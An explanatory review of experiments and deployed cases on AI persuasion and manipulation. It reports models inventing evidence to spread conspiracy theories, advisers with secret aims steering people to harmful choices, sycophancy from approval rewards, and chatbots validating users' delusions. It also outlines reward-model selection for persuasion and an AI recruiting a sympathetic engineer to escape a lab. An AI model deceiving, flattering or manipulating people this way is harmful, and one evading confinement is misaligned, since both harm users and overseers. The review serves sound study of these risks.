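A superintelligence would differ from the models that beat champion debaters, so it helps to know which changes make an AI more persuasive, and by how much. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) is the largest study of this question. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

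The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the listener to estimate the effect of each separately.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of several replies (leading companies' models) | 0.6 |
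| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The average effect was 9.4 points, so several of these gains are large by comparison. But they don't simply add up, because most seem to work the same way, by getting more facts into the conversation.

### Bigger models

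Language models get better at many tasks as they get bigger. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was true of persuasion. They had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size shifted opinions by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, added about 2.9 points.

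Bigger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer made a clear difference. The best models of 2024 already did both perfectly, so the researchers didn't expect single messages to get much more persuasive. The later Levers experiments fit that prediction, since single messages from GPT-4o and the much larger GPT-4.5 both had an effect of about 7 points. But both models were 40 to 50% more persuasive in conversation, so there was more room for improvement there.

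For conversations, the researchers compared 17 models whose training had used very different amounts of computing power, with the largest using more than 10,000 times as much as the smallest. They fitted the line

effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(training compute),

where a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 1.59 points, with a plausible range of 1.07 to 2.13. The trend was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained to chat in the same way.

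Among models that companies had trained with their own methods, larger models were not clearly more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although both of those models were probably trained with several times as much compute. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.6 points, so OpenAI's changes over those seven months added 3.2 points, more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

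### Extending the line

Starting from GPT-4o's 12 points, the number of tenfold increases needed to reach perfect persuasion, an effect of about 50 points, is

(50 − 12) / 1.59 ≈ 24.

The plausible range for the slope gives values from 18 to 36. Training GPT-4o took an estimated 4 × 10²⁵ calculations. With chips as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a training run 10²⁴ times larger would use more energy than the Sun gives off in a thousand years.

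This extrapolation extends a line fitted over fewer than five tenfold increases by another 24, so it isn't a forecast. The line would also have to flatten at some point, because someone who already agrees completely can't agree any more. But the extrapolation is still a strong reason to doubt that anyone could achieve perfect manipulation just by making the same kind of model bigger.

A new method could raise the whole line, as the GPT-4o update seems to have done. If AI gained another 3.5 points every year, it would reach 50 points in about 11 years. There is no good reason to expect that either, but the two calculations differ so much that we can't use the line to set a limit on AI persuasion in general. The line also describes only single conversations about policy.

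Updates since then don't seem to have helped nearly as much. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, in July 2026 on 60 issues from the Levers experiments. Opinions moved by 12.6 points, only slightly more than with GPT-4o over a year earlier, even though the researchers had picked issues on which people were relatively easy to persuade. The comparison is rough, because the newer model had shorter conversations and the researchers didn't compare participants with people who had no conversation. But AI also moved opinions by about 13 points in the contest with expert humans. AI became much better at mathematics and programming over the same period, so gains in those abilities don't seem to bring equal gains in persuasion.

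### Training a model to persuade

Post-training is further training, after a model has learned from text, that shapes how it behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds aimed at persuasion. In the first, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

The second method worked better. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a separate AI that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies and used the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small group with little money could therefore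 get much of the persuasive power of a leading model.

The gain was much smaller for the leading companies' models, averaging 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too alike for the choice to matter much. Suppose the persuasiveness of possible replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model always picks the best. The average gain is then

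- 1.6σ with 12 replies
- 1.9σ with 20 replies
- 3.2σ with 1,000 replies.

Picking the best of a model's replies gains little if the replies are all about equally good. Writing 50 times as many replies less than doubles the gain. This method also can't produce an approach the model would never have tried.

Reinforcement learning could do that, because it changes the model itself, making it more likely to do whatever earned a reward. But if someone changes their mind during a ten-message conversation, it's hard to tell which message was responsible. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) get around this by training on simulated listeners. After each message, their system measures the listener's beliefs from the probabilities the listener gives to possible answers, and rewards the persuader accordingly.

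A persuader trained this way may learn to persuade the simulation rather than people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared how real and simulated listeners change their minds during a conversation. A language model rated each conversation from 0 to 100 for how human the listener seemed. Real people scored 80, an ordinary chatbot playing a listener scored 65, and a simulation that kept track of several related beliefs scored 81. Better simulated listeners may therefore be possible, though one model's ratings are weak evidence. The choice of simulated listener also affected which of the leading models appeared to be the most persuasive.

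A company with hundreds of millions of users wouldn't need simulations, because it could collect 56,283 conversations very quickly and reward a model for what people went on to buy or sign. The Levers experiments can't show how persuasive such a model would become, because the researchers had far less data and used only survey answers. Training on actions might also lead a model to persuade in different ways. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that one fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to act.

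Developers might also unintentionally make a model more inclined to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of persuasion about harmless topics became more likely to try to persuade people on controversial and harmful topics without being asked. Trying to persuade more often doesn't mean that a model gets better at it.

### More facts, and more false ones

Each model in the Levers experiments received one of eight instructions. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible, which produced an average effect of 8.3 points. Telling the model to present facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Models did worse than with the simplest instruction when told to use deep canvassing (first asking about the listener's views at length) or moral reframing (tying the argument to the listener's values), two methods that political campaigners have used with some success.

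Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, though the contest with expert humans suggests that extra claims add less once a conversation already contains many.

Many of the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check all 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of two professional fact-checkers, who mostly agreed. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models became less accurate when they tried to supply more facts:

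| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5 (second experiment) | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | 72% | 82% |

False claims might have made the models more persuasive, or they might have been a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it became no more persuasive, which suggests a side effect. However, this was a weak test because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. There is better evidence across all the versions they tested, where those with more false claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims.

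Newer models may not have to be less accurate to be more persuasive. Given the same instruction to use facts, GPT-5.6 Terra made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the Levers experiments, and 95.7% of them were accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked the claims in nearly the same way, though more than a year later, when different information was online. A superintelligence would presumably know even more true facts that support its case and could mislead people by leaving out others, so fact-checking would offer little protection against it.

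Lying might still help an AI when the truth doesn't support its case, and listeners seem bad at noticing lies. In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether listeners thought it had lied.

### The most persuasive combination

To estimate the combined effect of AI model, training, instructions and personal information, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations would persuade people most. They then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects. These conversations actually shifted people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22 claims on average, about 30% of which were false.

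An effect of 15.9 points would be enormous for a political campaign, but it is less than a third of what perfect persuasion would require. The researchers note that their reward model could choose only among replies written under the same instruction. A system that could switch between approaches would probably do better.

Moore and colleagues asked 84 people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. Of these, 44 barely changed their opinion, while the other 40 shifted a lot early on and then drifted partly back. If other conversations follow this pattern, an AI could double its average effect by persuading more of the people who now barely respond. Pushing the easily persuaded further would help less, because some of them are already near the end of the opinion scale.

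Whether people can be persuaded doesn't depend only on how much they care about the subject. In another part of the same research, 106 people discussed their own decisions, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and GPT-5 shifted their views too.

### Repeated conversations and voice

One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the Levers experiments still showed 36 to 42% of the original effect. In the contest with expert humans, about 15% of AI's effect remained after roughly ten months. Almost nothing would have remained by then if the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts.

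Repeated conversations could build on what remains. Suppose each conversation adds 12 points and 40% of the total effect survives until the next one, a month later. The effect just after each conversation, E, would eventually settle where

E = 12 + 0.4E,

which gives 20 points. With weekly conversations and the same rate of forgetting, about 81% would survive from one to the next, and the formula gives 63 points, more than the scale allows. The later conversations would almost certainly add less than the first, since the AI would run out of new facts and the easily persuaded would already agree. How much less is the important question, and single conversations can't answer it.

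Researchers have only recently started to collect data on persuasion over repeated conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents more than 30,000 conversational turns between AI and 770 Italian adults who took part in four sessions, and it measures persuasion after each one. An AI companion would have far more than four sessions with a user in a year.

Voice may also make AI more persuasive. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. They told the model which side to take but didn't ask it to persuade anyone. In an experiment with 616 participants, opinions moved towards whichever side the model took, and more strongly when it argued that feminism hadn't gone far enough. Opinions also moved towards "not far enough" when the researchers gave the model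 no side. GPT-5 also changed people's minds in Moore and colleagues' audio test, which had only 24 participants. Neither experiment was a good test of whether speech is more persuasive than text.

The model in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment flattered people or avoided challenging them in nearly every conversation. This affected how people felt about the conversation but had no clear connection with how far their opinions moved. However, the researchers had few conversations without flattery for comparison, so they can't rule out that it helps persuade people.

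### An AI that knows its target

In the Levers experiments, giving the AI information about the listener made it only slightly more persuasive, though many people worry that an AI could manipulate them because it knows them so well. The information added 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than one point.

The models didn't know much about anyone. In the first experiment they received only the listener's initial rating and a short explanation of it in the listener's own words. In the later ones they could also use nine details:

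- age, gender and education
- ideology, party and political knowledge
- trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how important the issue seemed.

Some models had people's answers to a form filled in beforehand, but none had private messages, purchase history or information about anyone's debts, friendships or fears. The models without the form could also learn about people by talking to them. The experiments therefore measured what the form adds to a conversation, which is much less than everything an AI could gain from knowing someone.

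A small gain can also mean two quite different things. Suppose there are two arguments for a policy. Half of listeners move 12 points on hearing the first and 8 on hearing the second, and the other half do the reverse. An AI that chooses at random gets an average of 10 points. If a questionnaire lets it choose correctly 60% of the time, it gets

0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.4 points.

That is a gain of 0.4 points, about what the researchers found, but an AI that always chose correctly would gain 2 points. If the better argument were instead worth 10.4 points and the worse one 9.6, even an AI that always chose correctly would gain only 0.4. The Levers results fit both possibilities.

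Other research on tailoring is divided. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the Levers result with a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to people's bodily signals, also describes mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly tested tailoring.

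*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalisation "a decisive factor", citing GPT-4's success in debates when it had personal details about its opponent. But the figure it cites compares GPT-4 when it had those details with humans who didn't, so it combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. Separating the two would require comparing GPT-4 with and without the details.

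The Levers result is good evidence that basic personal details don't make an AI much better at arguing about policy. Even the listener's own explanation of their opinion, which should be quite useful to a persuader, added little. The result is much weaker evidence about manipulation. The same facts about a pension reform may persuade many different people, but a swindler who pretends to be someone's daughter has to know that the person has a daughter, and it helps to know what she sounds like.

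### Knowing what the AI wants

An AI's persuasiveness may depend more on what people know about it than on the information it has about them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some of their 1,500 participants a label identifying the chatbot as AI, a disclosure that European Union law has required of chatbot makers since August 2026. The label made practically no difference, probably because 98% of the participants who didn't see it also realised that they were talking to an AI.

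Another group saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot shifted their opinions about half as much, by 6.3 points. On the Levers trend line, making up that difference would take roughly 10,000 times as much compute. People who had read the instructions argued back more and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, which fits Mercier's view that listeners become more careful when they doubt a speaker's motives.

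The warning might work less well after people had seen it many times, and it requires someone to know the AI's aim and disclose it honestly. Laboratory staff guarding an AI that might want to escape could have such a warning from the start. They would still have reason to be careful, because the participants who had seen the chatbot's instructions moved towards its position anyway.

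## Experiments on deception, false beliefs and action

Arguing about pension reform is a mild form of influence, because a persuader can usually find true facts for either side and listeners lose nothing by agreeing. To control people, an AI would also have to make them believe falsehoods, choose things that are bad for them and act against their own wishes. Researchers have tested whether AI can instil false beliefs, steer people towards bad choices and get them to take small actions such as signing a petition.

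### Conspiracy theories, for and against

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that talking with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, so someone who had been 80% sure would typically end up 64% sure. Each of the 2,190 participants described a theory they believed, and the AI argued against it with facts chosen for that person. The effect was still present two months later and also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The conversations weakened belief in unrelated conspiracy theories too. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's checked claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

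This effect faded much less than the effect of political persuasion, which loses more than half its force within a month. Perhaps this is because believers can't easily forget a decisive fact once they learn it, while voters keep hearing the other side. The AI's reputation for neutrality doesn't seem essential, because Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human.

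If the AI succeeded because it was arguing for the truth, it should do worse when arguing for a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. An AI then argued either for the theory or against it. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed it to invent evidence.

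| Persuader | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | When it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

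On average, AI could instil belief in conspiracy theories about as well as it could reduce it. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. In the first experiment, participants also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than those against them.

The truth did have some advantages. When the unrestricted GPT-4o argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. The false beliefs were also easy to undo. When another copy of the AI corrected the false claims straight after the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The participant who was worried about aircraft ended up at 10%. To make a false belief last, an AI would therefore have to keep its victim away from corrections.

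The results don't conflict much with Mercier's view that people check new claims against what they already believe, because everyone in these experiments was undecided and so had little to check a claim against. Moving a person from 55 to 78 is also easier than persuading someone who is sure the Moon landings happened that they were faked, which nobody in these experiments tried to do.

Claude had the largest average effect when arguing for the theories, while making about half as many false claims as Gemini or Grok. This fits the earlier evidence that extra lies add little to persuasion. GPT-4o still raised belief slightly when instructed to be accurate, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. But the instruction cut its effect by about two-thirds, partly because in 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory at all.

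A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A developer can evidently train a model not to spread falsehoods on request. Such training protects people from a user who wants to deceive them, but it would help less against an AI that had developed its own aims and could choose when to be honest.

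The three recent models that followed the instructions raised belief by 16 to 23 points, compared with 12 for standard GPT-4o. The comparison with GPT-4o is loose because the experiments had different participants and the recent models wrote about twice as many words. Newer models have gained much less in persuasiveness on policy questions, but these results are a reason not to assume that persuasion has stopped improving in every area.

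### Choosing a president

Changing someone's vote in a presidential election should be harder than changing their mind about a theory they have barely considered. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that, on average, calls, visits, letters and advertising have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election.

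For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and paired each with a model that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). The researchers told the model to be respectful and stick to facts. On a 100-point scale of preference, the model moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards Harris and Harris supporters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site. The larger shift is about four times the effect of video adverts that other researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020.

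Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 and 2,118 people. The AI shifted opposition supporters by up to ten points. Scientific American reports that the largest shift was in another experiment, with about 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump, whom they had heard about almost daily for nine years. The pattern suggests that AI changes people's views more on subjects they know less about.

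A shift of 3.9 points doesn't mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides. Suppose Trump supporters' ratings were spread evenly from 0 (certain to vote for him) to 50 (undecided). If all of them moved 3.9 points towards Harris, only those who started within 3.9 points of the middle would cross it:

3.9 / 50 ≈ 8%.

Most supporters of a presidential candidate are surely more committed than this, so the real share would be smaller, but it could still decide a close election. David Rand, one of the researchers, called the American result "not a huge effect", though The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that he thinks effects of this size could sway a significant proportion of votes.

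Comparing the AI with adverts is fairer than comparing it with Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero. The advert tests, like the AI tests, measured opinions soon after people had paid attention to a message. Field experiments usually measure opinions later, among people who may have ignored the message. About a third of the AI's effect remained after more than a month, according to notes on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it's unclear how large the effect would be in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing this probably made them more careful, but a real campaign would struggle to get people to talk to its AI.

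### Advisers with a hidden aim

A manipulative AI would hide its aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to imagine either buying something or dealing with an emotional problem such as a conflict. Each of three scenarios offered four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful options included buying a product that didn't exist and blaming oneself.

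Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser and rated them again. One adviser simply tried to help. Another had a secret instruction to push a harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the secretly biased adviser, 41.5% when that adviser also had the tactics, and 12.8% with the helpful adviser. In the financial scenarios, people made harmful switches in about 60% of cases with either manipulative adviser. Sabour and colleagues give two figures for the helpful adviser in those scenarios, 28.3% and 35.8%, but even the higher one is more than 20 points below the rate for the manipulative advisers.

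The list of tactics made the AI easier to catch but not clearly more effective. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants who met the adviser with the list mentioned signs of ulterior motives without being asked about them, compared with 13% of those who met the adviser without it. Even so, at least three-quarters of participants called each manipulative adviser helpful.

These are very large effects for a short conversation, but the experiment made manipulation easy. Participants had no reviews to read and no money to lose, so it was reasonable to follow an adviser's recommendation about an imaginary product. Each combination of adviser and type of decision also had only about 40 people. The experiment shows that people often fail to notice a biased adviser, which is worrying, but it can't show how many would have paid for the product.

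### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of its model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, chose between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two health supplements. Some talked to Gemini, which had a secret goal of promoting one side. The researchers told it either to avoid deception or to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. A control group read cards that argued only for one option.

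The table gives the share of people who switched from the other side to the promoted one, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Subject | Cards | Gemini with a secret goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards are a tougher comparison than a chat about gardening because, like Gemini, they push people in one direction. Gemini clearly beat them on policy and finance. On health, it beat them only when told to manipulate, perhaps because its safety training made it stiff and repetitive on medical subjects. The health cards were also written as customer reviews, which people may trust more than an AI.

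The researchers measured how often Gemini tried to manipulate people separately from how often it succeeded. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked it to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when they had not. Its success rate was almost the same, at 49% against 46%, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the health conversations, the extra manipulation did help.

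Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the media. These are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

Counting tactics is also difficult. The researchers used another AI to do it, which agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57.3% of the hard cases. A company that tested its models only by counting manipulative phrases could therefore miss a dangerous AI that calmly chose the right facts, yet be alarmed by one that nagged people ineffectively. The researchers think both measurements matter because nagging and frightening people is bad in itself, even when it doesn't work.

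Results from one country may not hold in another. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to become more convinced of a view they already held, but more willing to sign, pay or seek further advice. Most research on AI persuasion asks British and American volunteers for their opinions, so it may not predict how people elsewhere would act.

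### Opinions and actions

The best evidence on whether AI can control what people do comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign.

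People who talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the first, they also gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus, or about 8p, to the organisation behind the petition. The AI added only 2.3 clicks in a more tedious task, where people could click a screen up to 100 times to raise more money.

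The researchers checked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, the correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. The fact-heavy approach that works well on opinions added the fewest signatures (16.2 points), while letting the AI mix all the strategies added the most (23.7 points).

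These correlations are very uncertain because the experiments compared so few versions. By a standard approximation, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any link hard to detect. The experiments don't prove that opinions and actions are unrelated, but they do show that researchers can't assume the AI that changes opinions most will also be the best at getting people to act.

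Opinions shifted mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Most people agree with many causes they have never done anything about, and a few minutes of encouragement can get them to act. This is mobilisation, which campaigners have long treated as separate from changing minds.

The petition results are weak evidence that AI can make people act against their wishes, since most of the extra signers wanted the petition to succeed anyway. An AI that got much better at changing opinions also wouldn't necessarily get better at producing actions. But an AI might not have to change anyone's mind. If it wanted to get out of a laboratory, it could look for an engineer who already felt that confining it was wrong and help that person act on that belief. Screening staff for such sympathies might protect a laboratory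 better than teaching them to win arguments.

The conspiracy experiments show a similar gap. In the last one, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. When AI argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, belief rose by more than 20 points, but the proportion willing to publish a supporting post rose by only 8 or 9, which could be due to chance. People who have started to believe a theory may still worry about looking foolish if they post about it.

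### What ethics rules keep out

The stakes in all of these experiments were deliberately low. Google DeepMind's researchers considered it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they invented the funds and supplements and told participants so afterwards. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable, although a real manipulator might seek them out. Costello and colleagues didn't let anyone publish a post supporting a conspiracy theory.

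Ethics rules also prevent researchers from finding out how long a harmful effect lasts. Costello and colleagues could wait two months to see whether people still doubted a conspiracy theory, because leaving them better informed did no harm. When AI had persuaded people to believe such a theory, the researchers had to correct the falsehoods immediately, so nobody knows how long those beliefs would have lasted.

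Obedience researchers faced the same problem decades ago. When the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's electric shock experiment in 2009, he stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the supposed victim first demands to be released. At that point, 70% of participants were ready to continue. Most people who went past 150 volts in Milgram's original experiment had gone all the way to 450, so Burger could reasonably guess what his own participants would have done. AI researchers have no such record of what happens beyond the point where they must stop.

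Experiments can test steps 1 and 2 of the influence scale, which compare AI with human persuaders, as long as the people being persuaded have little to lose. They can test only the easy part of step 3, which is moving most people on most matters. The hard part would include getting people to leave a husband, hand over their savings or betray an employer, and no ethics board would let a researcher try. Researchers who test AI on people without their consent, as some have done on internet forums, avoid some of these limits but still have a duty to avoid harm.

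Perfect manipulation, step 4, is easier to disprove than to demonstrate. In the finance task, 35% of people who started on the other side didn't switch after Gemini had done its best to manipulate them, even though the main choice involved only imaginary money. So Gemini 3 Pro isn't a perfect manipulator, at least within one conversation. If a future AI persuaded everyone in such a task, that would show only that it could persuade people to choose an imaginary investment.

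These limits bias the results in different directions. People guard their life savings more carefully than a £1 bonus, so laboratory figures probably exaggerate what one conversation could achieve when the stakes are high, though they may greatly understate what an AI could do with a year of daily contact. Researchers could ethically give volunteers a helpful AI companion for a year and measure how much they came to trust it, but they couldn't ethically test whether it could use that trust to ruin them.

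## What deployed chatbots show about influence

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, some for hours a day. Chat logs, company statistics, lawsuits and doctors' case reports show some of the effects. This evidence is less reliable than a randomised experiment, but it covers months of use and people with a lot to lose.

### Flattery by accident

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

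OpenAI didn't intend to make the model flatter users. It trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main reward signal, and 60% of users would give it a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores only 6, but 90% would approve of it. If approval has weight w, the total rewards are

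honest reply: 8 + 0.6w

flattering reply: 6 + 0.9w.

The flattering reply scores higher once w is greater than 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7. Training would then push the model towards flattery even though every user wanted good advice. OpenAI thinks the real cause was more complicated, with several changes combining to weaken the main signal.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company had no test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". This account comes from OpenAI itself, but it is probably accurate about the main events because it embarrasses the company.

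The GPT-4o episode shows that a company can make a model more manipulative without trying to, by rewarding it for pleasing people, though it doesn't show how much the flattery changed anyone's beliefs. The flattery was so crude that OpenAI noticed within days. A more capable model rewarded the same way might win approval in ways nobody would notice.

Users don't reliably give low ratings to conversations that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

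### Delusions in long conversations

Flattery can do the most damage to someone who is losing touch with reality. In 2026 a California woman sued OpenAI over her former partner, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. He had used GPT-4o for months and become convinced that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. When nobody took him seriously, she alleges, ChatGPT told him that "powerful forces" were watching him. She urged him to stop using it and get professional help. Instead, he asked ChatGPT about his mental health, and it gave his mental health the highest rating.

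He then harassed her with fake psychological reports he had written with GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. Police arrested him in January on charges that included bomb threats. If the lawsuit is accurate, the chatbot had taken the place of a second opinion from another person, which is one of the usual defences against manipulation.

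Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ and turned a manic episode into a delusion lasting weeks. He attempted suicide and survived. The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm* reports that he had repeatedly told the chatbot he was taking medication for the disorder. OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards help.

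By December 2026, one San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight American states had also sued in October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that the states cite flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and makes them dependent. OpenAI disputes claims that it caused the alleged harms. After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company, it argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

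A lawsuit presents one side's case, and lawyers choose which parts of the chat logs to quote. The logs can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without it. The courts may not settle that either. A central dispute in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because stricter liability rules apply to products.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses complete logs from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. These people or their families shared 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient.

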